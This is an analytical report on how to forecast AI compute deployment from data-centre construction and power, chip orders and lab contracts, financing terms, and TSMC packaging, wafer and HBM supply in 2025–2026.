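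Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest known AI data centre has doubled about every seven months since 2024. In September 2024 the largest was Colossus 1, with the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips. By March 2026 it was Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 690,000. The growth rate, 3.3-fold a year, comes from only ten data points, and it ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 when Epoch AI simulated errors in them. Record power capacity has grown more slowly, doubling every ten months, or about 2.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. More efficient chips account for the rest of the growth in compute.

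Power contracts and construction records are better evidence about training than about deployment. A large training run benefits from having its chips close together, but a provider can serve users from many sites. The owner of the largest site also doesn't necessarily serve the most people, since a site's owner and its user can be different companies. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, which xAI built.

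Gigawatt-scale sites give outside observers at least a year's warning. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), sites take between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to a gigawatt of facility power. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and it can say so with some confidence because a larger site would already be visible. The industry as a whole has not become faster with experience. Latitude Media reported that BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, found that data centre development times hadn't changed, and that developers blamed permits and grid connections.

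In November 2025 Epoch AI forecast when the first five sites would reach one gigawatt of facility power. Its more recent figures are for IT power, so the last column of the table adds cooling and losses at Epoch AI's usual rates. The exceptions are dates from Cleanview, which also tracks sites by satellite.

| Site | Main users | Forecast date for 1 GW | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
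| New Carlisle | Anthropic | January 2026 | Passed 1 GW in March (Cleanview) |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceX, Anthropic | February 2026 | Above 1 GW, reached after early April |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft, OpenAI | March 2026 (borderline) | About 0.8 GW |
| Prometheus | Meta | May 2026 | Probably below 0.7 GW |
| Abilene | OpenAI | July 2026 | About 1.2 GW |

Three of the five had passed a gigawatt. New Carlisle was two months late and Colossus 2 probably about five, since in June Epoch AI was still projecting completion in July. Abilene may have been up to four months late. These are modest errors for construction projects, but the forecasts were made only two to eight months ahead, for sites already well under way. Epoch AI now gives a margin of three months either way for dates at the largest sites and six months for others.

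The two misses may have as much to do with measuring the sites as with building them. Epoch AI's data from June 2026 list no further expansion at Fairwater Atlanta, so the forecast probably overstated its size. Prometheus is harder to explain, because Epoch AI credited it with 760,000 H100e in May, but it was not among the five largest sites by compute in November, when the fifth-largest had 637,000. Epoch AI has presumably lowered its estimate or changed which buildings it counts as one campus.

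Trackers can disagree even about a well-known site. According to Epoch AI's data, Abilene reached about half its planned compute in late May 2026, which would be four of its eight buildings. But Cleanview reported that the third and fourth buildings, which permits had scheduled for March, were still not online in June.

How many American projects were late in 2026 depends on which ones are counted. According to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), Sightline Climate found in February that up to 11 GW of capacity due that year showed no signs of construction and only 5 GW was under way. By April Bloomberg had used Sightline's data, and headlines followed warning of delay or cancellation for about half the year's openings, such as Wilkins's *Almost Half of US Data Centers That Were Supposed to Open* (2026). Knuhtsen and colleagues objected that Sightline mostly follows large,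 well-publicised projects, which are the most likely to be delayed. By their satellite count, the two biggest cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction. Their forecast of what the large cloud companies would build for themselves by the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1% in six months.

SemiAnalysis sells that forecast and keeps the site data private, so outsiders cannot check it. Still, the two sides disagree less than it seems from the headlines. Many announced projects can fail without reducing expected capacity if careful forecasters never counted on them. Sightline itself expected more capacity to open in 2026 than in 2025, when a record of nearly 6 GW opened.

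Some delays affected the leading AI companies. The Decoder reported that OpenAI and Oracle gave up a plan to add six buildings at Abilene because the extra power was at least a year away. Microsoft later took the space, so the capacity was not lost. Tom's Hardware reported that Oracle also delayed several other sites for OpenAI from 2027 to 2028 because of shortages of labour and materials.

Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico, also for OpenAI, has had repeated trouble getting permits and a gas supply for its on-site power plant. Its developers first applied for two gas plants, each with an emissions cap just under 250 tons a year, the threshold for a much longer federal review. One plant could have emitted 521 tons of nitrogen oxides, but the developers requested a cap of 248.9. The state regulator said it could not enforce limits so close to the threshold. In April 2026, after about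 7,155 public comments, the developers switched to fuel cells, which pollute far less. But fuel cells also need gas, and the state had refused to let the gas pipeline cross its land. In August, the state's supreme court suspended the permit process.

SemiAnalysis' forecast for Jupiter shows how uncertain such dates are. In June the firm expected first power in 2029, but by September Holbrook and colleagues expected gas to arrive in April or May 2027 and the plant to reach its full 2.45 GW in mid-2028.

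*OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026) reports that, with gigawatt projects behind schedule, the two companies began looking for sites of only 20 to 30 MW to meet immediate demand. Matching one giant campus would take about 40 of these sites, but each could serve many users and may be able to draw spare power from a local grid that could never support a gigawatt. Small sites also make deployment harder to track, because satellite databases are most likely to miss them.

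### Will American power supply hold deployment back?

*The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion* (Bryant, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley expects American data centre developers to be short of about a third of the electricity they need through 2028. The bank bases that need on running all the chips it expects manufacturers to sell, so the shortfall would leave more chips than places to put them. Bryant adds that half of the large projects announced for 2026 had not broken ground by October, and that companies building their first data centre account for almost half of the planned US capacity. S&P Global expects the power shortage to be worst through 2028 and 2029, when new gas plants begin to catch up with demand.

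Dylan Patel, who founded SemiAnalysis, is among those who think the industry can get round the problem, though he largely agrees that the grid is short of capacity. Ontiveros and colleagues, including Patel, expect spare dependable capacity on the US grid to run out by 2027. PJM's latest capacity auction already left it about 6.5 GW short of its target. But the analysts forecast that yearly additions of US data centre capacity will rise from 21 GW in 2026 to 84 GW in 2030, with on-site generation powering well over half of new capacity from 2028. The grid would still contribute through new plants and hybrid sites that combine their own generators with a grid connection.

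The argument rests mainly on what AI companies can afford. SemiAnalysis puts the cost of an on-site power plant at about $5 billion per gigawatt of IT power and estimates that selling access to models can bring in $100 billion per gigawatt a year. The average return is lower because much of a company's compute goes to research and earns nothing directly. But even a tenth of that revenue would cover the cost of the plant in about six months. Such a company will pay extra for less efficient generators if they arrive a year sooner.

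AI companies also accept lower reliability than they used to. Meta aims for only 99% uptime at many of its own AI data centres, which allows more than three and a half days of outage a year and requires much less backup equipment. When the big gas turbines sold out, buyers turned to engines and fuel cells. Holbrook and colleagues count 22 manufacturers with large orders for off-grid data centres, up from 12 a year earlier, and 75 GW of binding equipment orders.

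Those orders are much firmer than announcements, but few plants are running. Holbrook and colleagues expect on-site plants to power only about 3 GW of US data centre capacity by the end of 2026. The title of Patel's article raises the prospect of more than 40 GW by 2028, which would require the total to more than triple in each of the following two years. Some buyers have also ordered turbines without a site for them, hoping to resell their place in the queue.

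Experience with on-site power is mixed so far. Abilene's first two buildings were ready in a year, faster than any others Cleanview had measured. But Crusoe's chief executive put its costs at $19.2 billion per gigawatt including the gas plants, compared with a usual $9 billion to $11 billion for a building without chips. New Carlisle, using grid power, passed a gigawatt before Abilene did. Off-grid plants also have to cope with sudden swings in demand that a large grid would absorb. At Colossus 1, the load jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, so xAI had to install large batteries to protect the generators. SemiAnalysis estimates that the whole construction boom will be 288,000 workers short in 2027.

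Patel is probably right that power won't stop the richest AI companies from expanding, since several of them opened very large sites in 2026 despite the delays. It is much less clear whether companies can build on-site power plants fast enough to prevent a shortage across the industry. Operators can replace old chips with new ones that do more computation on the same power, so Morgan Stanley's forecast doesn't imply a third less AI work. Bryant points to chip orders as a way to tell which view is right. Amazon usually buys servers only a few months before a building opens, so orders for new chips should start to slow if buildings fall far enough behind.

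## What do chip orders and computing contracts show?

A site's power supply and buildings show how many AI chips it could run, but not who will use them. Orders and contracts can help, because they usually name a supplier, a buyer and a date. But they are easy to misread, because some of the biggest deals in the news were never orders, and the same chips can appear in several companies' accounts.

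### From order to use

Outsiders could follow Anthropic's purchases of Google's TPUs almost from the start, because Google develops the chips with Broadcom, a listed company that also sells them in complete racks. In September 2025 Broadcom told investors that an unnamed customer had ordered $10 billion of custom chips. In October Anthropic announced a deal for up to a million TPUs that would bring more than a gigawatt of capacity online by the end of 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic announces massive AI chip deal with Google*. In December Broadcom identified Anthropic as the customer and disclosed another order worth $11 billion, as the German site wallstreet-online's *Paukenschlag* reported.

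By August 2026, the first TPU racks bought with money from Anthropic's lenders were being installed. Epoch AI expects the lenders to release the $34.5 billion in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the racks arrive, with about $24 billion paid out by summer 2027. If these are the racks Anthropic ordered in 2025, the first public sign of the order came at most eleven months before installation began, and for three of those months observers didn't know who the buyer was.

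Most large purchases go through similar steps:

| Step | Where outsiders can see it | Usual wait for the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Letter of intent | Press releases | Months, if a contract follows at all |
| Firm order or lease | Supplier's backlog (orders it has yet to deliver), buyer's purchase commitments, loan terms | 12 to 18 months |
| Delivery | Supplier's revenue, loans paid out in stages | Weeks to 6 months |
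| Installation | Cloud company's revenue, first rent payments | Short, if the lab is ready |
| Use by a lab | The lab's own accounts, if it publishes them | None |

Anthropic bought some of its capacity 12 to 18 months in advance, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. A supplier's revenue can suggest that chips have arrived when they haven't. Epoch AI notes that NVIDIA may record a sale when a server manufacturer takes the chips, before any cloud company has them.

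Private labs don't have to publish accounts, but their suppliers and investors often do. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, cites Amazon's quarterly report, which describes a credit facility that becomes available to Anthropic as Amazon reaches milestones in delivering compute. If Anthropic can draw on it, Amazon has presumably delivered some of the capacity.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

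Anthropic described its contracts much more fully in October and November 2026, in the prospectus for its stock-market listing. It reported commitments of $895.4 billion through 2045. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* reports that almost all of the money is for computing, and The Indian Express reports that Anthropic largely cannot back out of the deals.

National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* reports that Anthropic's table of contractual obligations contains only about $320 billion of the total. The rest is presumably mostly leases that haven't started and contracts that Anthropic signed after September. Both figures exclude another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under agreements with no fixed amount. These agreements probably include deals for more TPUs and for AMD's chips, since Tom's Hardware's figures for those two add up to about the same amount.

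Tom's Hardware compiled the main contracts from the October version of the prospectus:

| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (TPU leases) | About $161.2 billion | Five years from the start of each lease | Only after a default |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
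| Amazon | At least $110 billion | April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | Only after a serious breach, or for capacity not delivered |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | 2033 | Only after a breach or missed targets |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | 2034 | Partly, if Lambda fails to secure a building in time |

The SpaceX contract is much weaker evidence of future capacity than its size suggests. Either Anthropic or SpaceX can give notice to terminate once the initial periods end in January and March 2027, so SpaceX could take the capacity back. If either left early, Anthropic would pay less than $20 billion for 2027, even at the full rate of $3.1 billion a month.

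Anthropic must pay Google and Amazon a minimum amount whether or not it uses their chips. But a contract that binds the buyer to pay doesn't ensure that the supplier delivers on time. Nscale, a cloud company, bills Anthropic only for capacity that it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted.

These totals also go out of date quickly. In late September, CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reported on a confidential draft in which Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion with six partners. About 80% of that was non-cancelable or payable regardless of use. The draft put the SpaceX deal at up to $84.5 billion and Microsoft's at $31.4 billion, well below the October figures. New contracts explain part of the rise to $895.4 billion, but the totals also cover different obligations. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through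 2045* warns against treating such figures as interchangeable.

Converting dollars into gigawatts gives only a rough answer. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put the rent for a gigawatt at $10 billion to $13 billion a year. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything, enough to rent about 8 to 10 gigawatts at that price. The true figure could be higher, because the Broadcom leases cover equipment but not buildings or electricity.

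People with knowledge of Anthropic's plans told reporters that it would have more than 3.5 gigawatts of capacity in 2026 and aimed to double that in 2027, according to The Indian Express. Mint's *Why was Claude Mythos really delayed?* reported that OpenAI had made a similar estimate in an April memo to investors, which forecast that Anthropic would have 7 to 8 gigawatts in 2027. Some outside forecasts that Epoch AI cited in May were higher, at 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. Those forecasters were either too optimistic or counting capacity differently.

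Much of this capacity won't serve customers. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and Tom's Hardware calculates that at most 27% of it went on paying customers and 7% on free users. The other two thirds went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. Serving customers cost about 2.3 times as much as a year earlier, while revenue was 14 times as high. Revenue depends on prices as well as usage, but a forecaster who expected it to grow in step with serving costs would have greatly underestimated it.

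### Announcements that shrank

Unlike Anthropic's figures, which come from contracts, several of OpenAI's best-known figures came from plans. One was the $100 billion that NVIDIA would invest in OpenAI under a partnership. In February 2026, after reports that NVIDIA was having second thoughts, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that OpenAI had only invited it to invest "up to $100 billion" and that it would invest one step at a time. *OpenAI's Sam Altman concerned by possible effect of supply chain disruption* (Combs, 2026) describes how the doubts spread to Oracle, which felt the need to say publicly that its dealings with OpenAI were unaffected.

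Yet OpenAI didn't stop ordering chips. By August, Huang was telling investors that OpenAI had committed to large deployments of NVIDIA systems through 2030, totaling about 12 gigawatts (Duprey, 2026, *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning to Investors*). The headline investment was therefore a poor guide to demand for chips. Huang's statement is better evidence, though weaker than a minimum payment recorded in the buyer's own accounts.

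OpenAI's spending plans have also changed. In November 2025 Sam Altman, its chief executive, said it had committed to spend $1.4 trillion on computing over eight years, Republic World (2025) reported. By April 2026 the company was talking about $600 billion through 2030, which Tangermann, in *OpenAI’s Latest Thing It’s Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad*, noted was less than half the original promise. Because the two plans cover different periods, the yearly cut was closer to a third. Spread evenly, $1.4 trillion over eight years is $175 billion a year, and $600 billion over five is $120 billion. OpenAI has since raised its projection to about $750 billion through 2030, according to The Indian Express' *‘Terrible’ to have RAM sitting in PCs*.

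OpenAI announced Stargate, its $500 billion data-centre programme, in January 2025 as a joint venture with several funders, but it became a series of separate agreements between pairs of companies, according to Semafor's *Tech firms spend billions on computing power*. Construction at the Abilene site went ahead anyway, so a forecaster would have learned more from the building permits than from following the joint venture.

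### Counting the same demand twice

Orders can mislead even when every company reports its expectations honestly. At a Semafor event on 16 November 2026, Altman said that many companies now make AI chips and that many of them expect to sell most of their output to OpenAI, Anthropic and a few others. Duprey quotes him complaining that these chipmakers approach the supply chain "assuming that we're going to buy all of their chips".

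*奥特曼：芯片厂商在高估OpenAI需求* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 格隆汇, gives a longer version of the answer. For a long time there was essentially one supplier, so people planning factory capacity could ask companies like OpenAI how much they expected to need and get a fair idea of total chip demand. Now several suppliers may each be planning to meet the same demand.

Suppose a lab will have data centres for 10 gigawatts of chips in 2028, and three chipmakers each expect to supply it with 8 gigawatts. Their plans add up to 24 gigawatts, but the lab can run at most 10. If the chipmakers reserve memory and factory capacity for all 24, their suppliers will overestimate demand too.

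Altman's company, OpenAI, is a large customer of these suppliers and may benefit if they compete harder for its orders. He also said underlying demand was solid and the problem was whether supply and demand would match over shorter periods. For now, suppliers report shortages. The memory maker Micron has buyers for more than 75% of what it will ship in its 2027 financial year and says it cannot see when supply will catch up. Coherent, which makes optical components, has nearly sold out for 2027.

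These figures don't refute Altman, because orders for parts would include any double counting by the chipmakers who placed them. Rental prices are better evidence, since people seldom rent chips they don't plan to use soon. The price of renting an NVIDIA H100, a 2022 chip, rose by about 30% between November 2025 and the following spring, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck*. The shortage was evidently real then, but some orders for 2028 may not reflect real demand.

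Another reason for caution is that some suppliers help fund their customers' purchases. Duprey reports that NVIDIA expects about a quarter of its business next year to come from AI labs that it supports financially. Those orders depend partly on NVIDIA's willingness to keep supporting the buyers.

Analysts can make a similar error by adding up figures from companies along one supply chain. Lambda, another cloud company, rents NVIDIA chips to Anthropic, so the same chips can appear in NVIDIA's sales, Lambda's contracts and Anthropic's commitments. Loans can be double-counted too. Anthropic's lenders are financing more than a gigawatt of TPUs and, separately, 1.43 gigawatts of data centres, but the TPUs will go into those data centres. Adding the two would give at least 2.4 gigawatts, but the data centres can power only 1.43. Counting at only one stage, preferably installed chips, is safer.

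### Owners and users

A company can own many chips and still have few available for its AI lab. Epoch AI estimated both ownership and use for the five developers with the most compute at the end of 2025. It considers the use estimates more tentative than its usual data.

| Company | Owned | Used for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Google | About 5 million H100e | Slightly under half of Google's total |
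| Meta | About 2.3 million H100e | Roughly half of Meta's total, plus some rented chips |
| OpenAI | Very little | About 1.7 million H100e |
| Anthropic | Very little | 1 million H100e or more |
| xAI | Most of what it used | 0.6 to 0.7 million H100e |

Together, the five probably used less than half of the world's operating AI compute. Much of the rest probably went to smaller developers, openly available models, image and video generation, and social media recommendation systems.

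Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, while OpenAI rented nearly all of the compute it used. A ranking by ownership would therefore put Google far ahead of OpenAI. But Google DeepMind had to share Google's compute with the company's cloud business and products such as recommendation systems. Epoch AI isn't sure that DeepMind had more compute than OpenAI.

Ownership still matters, because owners decide who gets the chips when a contract ends. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing to Anthropic and sell its models, but they also develop competing ones. Anthropic has struggled to get enough capacity from them as they increasingly see it as a competitor, according to RTTNews' *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026). But some owners will rent even to a direct rival, as xAI did with Colossus 1.

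The leading labs have been able to increase their compute faster than the world's supply has grown because a large share of it was held by others. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's tripled. In a simple illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute between them and keep outgrowing the total at that rate. They would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. By then they could take little more from other users, and their growth would depend on how many new chips the world could make.

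### Is money the real limit?

Epoch AI concluded from Anthropic's borrowing that money was unlikely to limit frontier compute in the near term. How far that conclusion applies depends on why lenders were willing to lend to Anthropic.

A company created for the purpose borrows money to buy the TPU racks and leases them to Anthropic, whose rent repays the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or find a buyer for the racks. Broadcom then covers whatever the senior lenders, who are repaid first, are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion.

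The senior lenders supplied $30 billion. Junior lenders supplied another $4.5 billion without Broadcom's guarantee and charge 8.5%, compared with 5.75% on most of the senior debt. According to Epoch AI, the guarantee is worth at most this 2.75 percentage point difference to lenders, because the senior lenders are also repaid first.

The five data centres have similar arrangements. Fluidstack, a cloud company, will rent the buildings from their developers and supply the capacity to Anthropic. Google has promised to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. Even so, the debt for the Lake Mariner site carries 7.75% interest, which Epoch AI thinks reflects the risk of construction delays and the limits of Google's support.

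Only 13% of the TPU debt lacked Broadcom's support, so the case doesn't show that investors would have lent as much on Anthropic's credit alone. A lab that grows more slowly or has suppliers less eager to help might not get such terms.

A larger deal in October 2026 was harder to arrange. Banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to provide $63 billion for more Broadcom chips, which Anthropic will lease from 2027. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said the deal "validates that there is capital available", according to Asianet Newsable's *Broadcom Partners With Wall Street Bigwigs To Forge $63B Deal*. But Tan had spent almost two months persuading the banks. Some grew uneasy in the final weeks but stayed in the deal after winning higher interest rates and further assurances from Broadcom, according to a Wall Street Journal account cited in *Broadcom договорилась с банками о кредитах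 на $63 млрд*, from the Russian site ServerNews.

UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* explains that if Anthropic defaults, Broadcom will pay the difference between 72.5% of the outstanding amount and whatever the equipment sells for. For example, if Anthropic owed $40 billion and the equipment sold for $15 billion, Broadcom would pay $14 billion and the lenders would lose $11 billion. Resale price is a particular worry with TPUs because fewer companies are set up to use them than NVIDIA's GPUs.

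Broadcom could owe about $43 billion under this guarantee, on top of the $29 billion from the earlier deal. It has also agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion, according to Reuters' *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips*. Together these come to $114 billion, about what Broadcom expects to earn from AI chips in its 2027 financial year. Broadcom is unlikely to owe all of it at once, since a loan that pays Anthropic's rent makes a default less likely. But the credit rating agency Moody's has warned that the risk would rise if Broadcom did several such deals in a short time, Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026) reports. Lenders could lose confidence in Broadcom's guarantees while they still have money to lend.

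Anthropic was short of computing in 2026 even though it had plenty of cash. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. In the same quarter it relied on $5 billion of short-term computing that cost significantly more than its long contracts, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*. It was also looking for small sites that it could use sooner. It would have had little reason to do either if it could have bought more capacity on normal terms.

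Money is a tighter limit for companies with weaker credit. A sponsored article in The Information argued that capital is the real bottleneck, based on a panel of executives from three AI cloud companies that all need to raise a lot of it. Nick Robbins of CoreWeave said in the article that investors would always finance projects for customers with investment-grade credit ratings. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's bonds are one notch below investment grade, which helps explain why its lenders wanted guarantees. But Lambda's finance chief, Charles Fisher, told the panel that the problem could be less about capital than about timing, since customers want computing long before a new data centre is ready.

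Money could also limit the leading labs later. Epoch AI expects global investment in AI to run at nearly $1 trillion a year in 2026. Once the labs use most of the world's compute, that investment would have to more than double every year to sustain fourfold yearly growth, even with better chips. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically.

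## What do packaging and memory supply show?

Suppliers can fill chip orders only as fast as a few factories can make the parts and join them together. Advanced logic chips, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and the packaging that combines them into an accelerator have run short at different times since 2023. Supply figures for these inputs are a useful check on everyone's plans, but they are a better guide to how much AI hardware will exist than to who will use it.

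### How an accelerator is made

Chip manufacture starts with a silicon wafer, a disc 300 millimetres across. A factory builds many copies of a circuit on the wafer, then cuts it into rectangles called dies. The logic dies, which do the arithmetic, need the most advanced manufacturing processes. The industry calls these processes 5-nanometre, 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre, from oldest to newest. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC, a Taiwanese company, has about 90% of the world's capacity for advanced logic.

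Memory companies, chiefly SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make HBM by stacking eight or twelve memory dies. In the packaging step, TSMC mounts the logic dies and HBM stacks close together on an interposer, a thin layer with very fine wiring, and attaches the assembly to a base called a substrate. TSMC calls this process Chip on Wafer on Substrate, or CoWoS. NVIDIA's Blackwell combines two large GPU dies with eight HBM stacks, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. Testing the finished unit reportedly takes three to four times as long for Blackwell as for the previous generation, and could take up to seven times as long for its successor, Rubin, so test equipment may become a bottleneck too.

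Epoch AI assumes that factories make an accelerator's logic dies about 16 weeks before it ships and package them about 8 weeks before. The HBM has to be ready by then. Installation takes another one or two quarters, so a new logic die is roughly seven to ten months from doing work for users, and a chip entering packaging is five to eight months away.

That is less warning than a construction site gives, and outsiders lose some of it waiting for data. TSMC reports its revenue from each process generation only after a quarter ends, and it does not publish its packaging capacity. Plans to expand give more notice. In July 2026 packaging equipment took at least seven to nine months to arrive (Chen, 2026, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*). A wafer factory takes longer. In October TSMC announced an extra 3-nanometre factory in Tainan that will start volume production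 in the first half of 2028 (张, *台积电法说会*, which includes a Chinese transcript of the company's call with analysts). An analyst can therefore put a rough upper limit on wafer supply more than a year ahead, because any factory that will be producing by then is already under construction.

### Epoch AI's study of 2025

Epoch AI estimated how much of the world's 2025 supply of each input went into accelerators from NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon, the four largest designers of AI chips. It first had to estimate the supply:

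- For logic, its analysts divided TSMC's revenue from 3- to 5-nanometre processes by estimated wafer prices and scaled the result up by TSMC's market share. This gave 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers.
- For HBM, they used the dollar value of the market. Micron had put it at $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, which came to $31.6 billion for the relevant months.
- For packaging, they took outside estimates of CoWoS capacity at the end of each year and drew a straight line between them. Capacity rose from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later, for a total of 580,000 to 625,000 wafers.

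The analysts shifted each period to allow for manufacturing lags. Accelerators that shipped in 2025 contained logic made from about September 2024 to August 2025, so the logic supply for them is a third of 2024's output plus two thirds of 2025's.

Next they estimated how many chips each company had sold, mainly from financial filings and analysts' reports. For NVIDIA and AMD they also allowed for changes in stocks of parts, half-finished chips and unsold ones. They then converted chips into inputs. For wafers, the calculation is essentially

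wafers used = chips made ÷ (chips per wafer × yield)

where yield is the fraction of chips that work.

Many of these inputs are uncertain, including prices, yields and the lags. Epoch AI gave each one a range and ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for every input, with likelier values drawn more often, and recalculates the shares. The published result is the median, with an interval containing 90% of the simulated results.

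The four designers used over 90% of CoWoS capacity and over 90% of the HBM supply by value, but only about 12% of advanced logic. Their chips nearly filled the packaging lines, so they could get many more accelerators only if someone built more lines. Most advanced wafers went into phones, PCs and other products, so accelerator designers could hope to get more logic by outbidding some of the companies that made those products. Epoch AI concludes that packaging and HBM were the main limits on production in 2025.

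The evidence of a shortage is stronger for packaging than for memory. The study compares CoWoS use with available capacity, so a share above 90% means there was little to spare. But for HBM it compares purchases with the size of the market. Accelerators would account for most of that market even in a glut, because few other products use HBM. Prices and sold-out production are better evidence of an HBM shortage.

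The study also relies heavily on estimates. Epoch AI infers the number of chips from revenue and estimates die sizes, yields and how much of NVIDIA's inventory is AI chips. The study probably understates Google's and Amazon's use, because it leaves out their inventories of parts. An error in the number of chips would move all three shares in the same direction, but no plausible error of that kind would close the gap between 12% and 90%.

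A bigger problem with applying the result to 2026 is that the study treats 3- to 5-nanometre wafers as one supply. Most accelerators in 2025 used the older processes in that range, so the low share is weak evidence of whether the newest process could supply enough wafers once every designer wanted them.

### From CoWoS wafers to accelerators

Packaging capacity is usually quoted in wafers a month. To convert it,

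accelerators per year = wafers per month × 12 × good packages per wafer

The number of accelerators per wafer depends on the size of the chips. The Taiwanese research firm DIGITIMES expects companies to ship 26 million high-end accelerators in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. TSMC would package 85.8% of them, or 22.3 million, and its customers would need 2.165 million CoWoS wafers. That is an average of about 10.3 accelerators per wafer. The true average is a little higher, because some of the wafers will carry server processors instead.

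The table applies this ratio to several capacity estimates. The two from Goldman Sachs appear in Comptoir Hardware's *TSMC veut augmenter ses tarifs* (2026).

| Estimate | Wafers a month | Wafers a year | Accelerators a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity at the end of 2025 | 70,000 | 0.84 million | 8.7 million |
| Average capacity in 2026 (Goldman Sachs) | 106,000 | 1.275 million | 13.1 million |
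| Demand in 2027 (DIGITIMES) | 180,000 | 2.165 million | 22.3 million |
| Average capacity in 2027 (Goldman Sachs) | 227,500 | 2.73 million | 28.1 million |

The number of packages per wafer will fall as packages get bigger. TSMC now mass-produces packages up to five times the size of a reticle field and plans to reach nine and then fourteen times, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers*. A reticle field is the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once, about 858 square millimetres, and a wafer is about 70,700. By area alone, a wafer has room for at most 16 of the largest current packages, nine of the next size or five of the largest planned. Fewer fit in practice because the packages are rectangular and the wafer is round. Doubling the number of CoWoS wafers may therefore produce far fewer than twice as many accelerators, although each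 larger one will do more work.

Packaging, like any single input, gives only an upper limit. Even at 1.5 kilowatts of site power each, which is less than a GB300 needs, 26 million accelerators would draw 39 gigawatts, more than a third of the data-centre capacity that TechInsights expects the world to add in five years. SemiAnalysis is far more optimistic about construction, and some of the new chips will replace old ones, but the comparison suggests that many chips could be made before there are buildings to house them. TSMC is concerned enough about this risk to send its own staff to check construction and power at American data centres. In October its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that the feedback was good and the cloud companies were well prepared.

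### From packaging to wafers, and partly back

By January 2026, Wei was describing a shortage that went beyond packaging. In TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei recalled asking cloud companies whether they had enough power. They replied that they had started planning for it five or six years earlier, and that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck".

Two months later, SemiAnalysis's *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) judged that 3-nanometre wafers and memory had become the main limits, while CoWoS was still tight but easing. NVIDIA, Google and Amazon were all moving their main accelerators to TSMC's 3-nanometre process during 2026, where they had to compete with Apple and other designers of phone and PC chips. The analysts estimated that AI would take just under 60% of the process's output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. TSMC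 could not add much capacity quickly because it had run out of cleanroom space and had to put up new buildings before installing equipment.

Chiam and colleagues calculate that if TSMC gave AI chips a quarter of the 3-nanometre wafers meant for smartphones in 2026, it could make about 0.7 million more Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million more of Google's TPU v7. The extra chips would also need memory and packaging.

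Packaging stayed tight for longer than SemiAnalysis' description suggested. In June, TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) cited investors who thought CoWoS supply was about 20% short of demand and expected the gap to halve by the end of the year. In July, Wei told analysts in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that packaging was so tight that "now it limits my customers' growth". According to Chen's *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (2026), 3- and 2-nanometre wafers and CoWoS were all in short supply by mid-September.

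These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Chiam and colleagues explain that TSMC plans its packaging capacity around the 3-nanometre wafers it expects to have, since extra packaging lines would be useless without chips to package. Wafer production and packaging can therefore both be full at once, so a full packaging line doesn't prove that packaging is the binding constraint. Wei's statement is stronger evidence that it is, because packaging can limit customers' growth only if they could otherwise get more chips.

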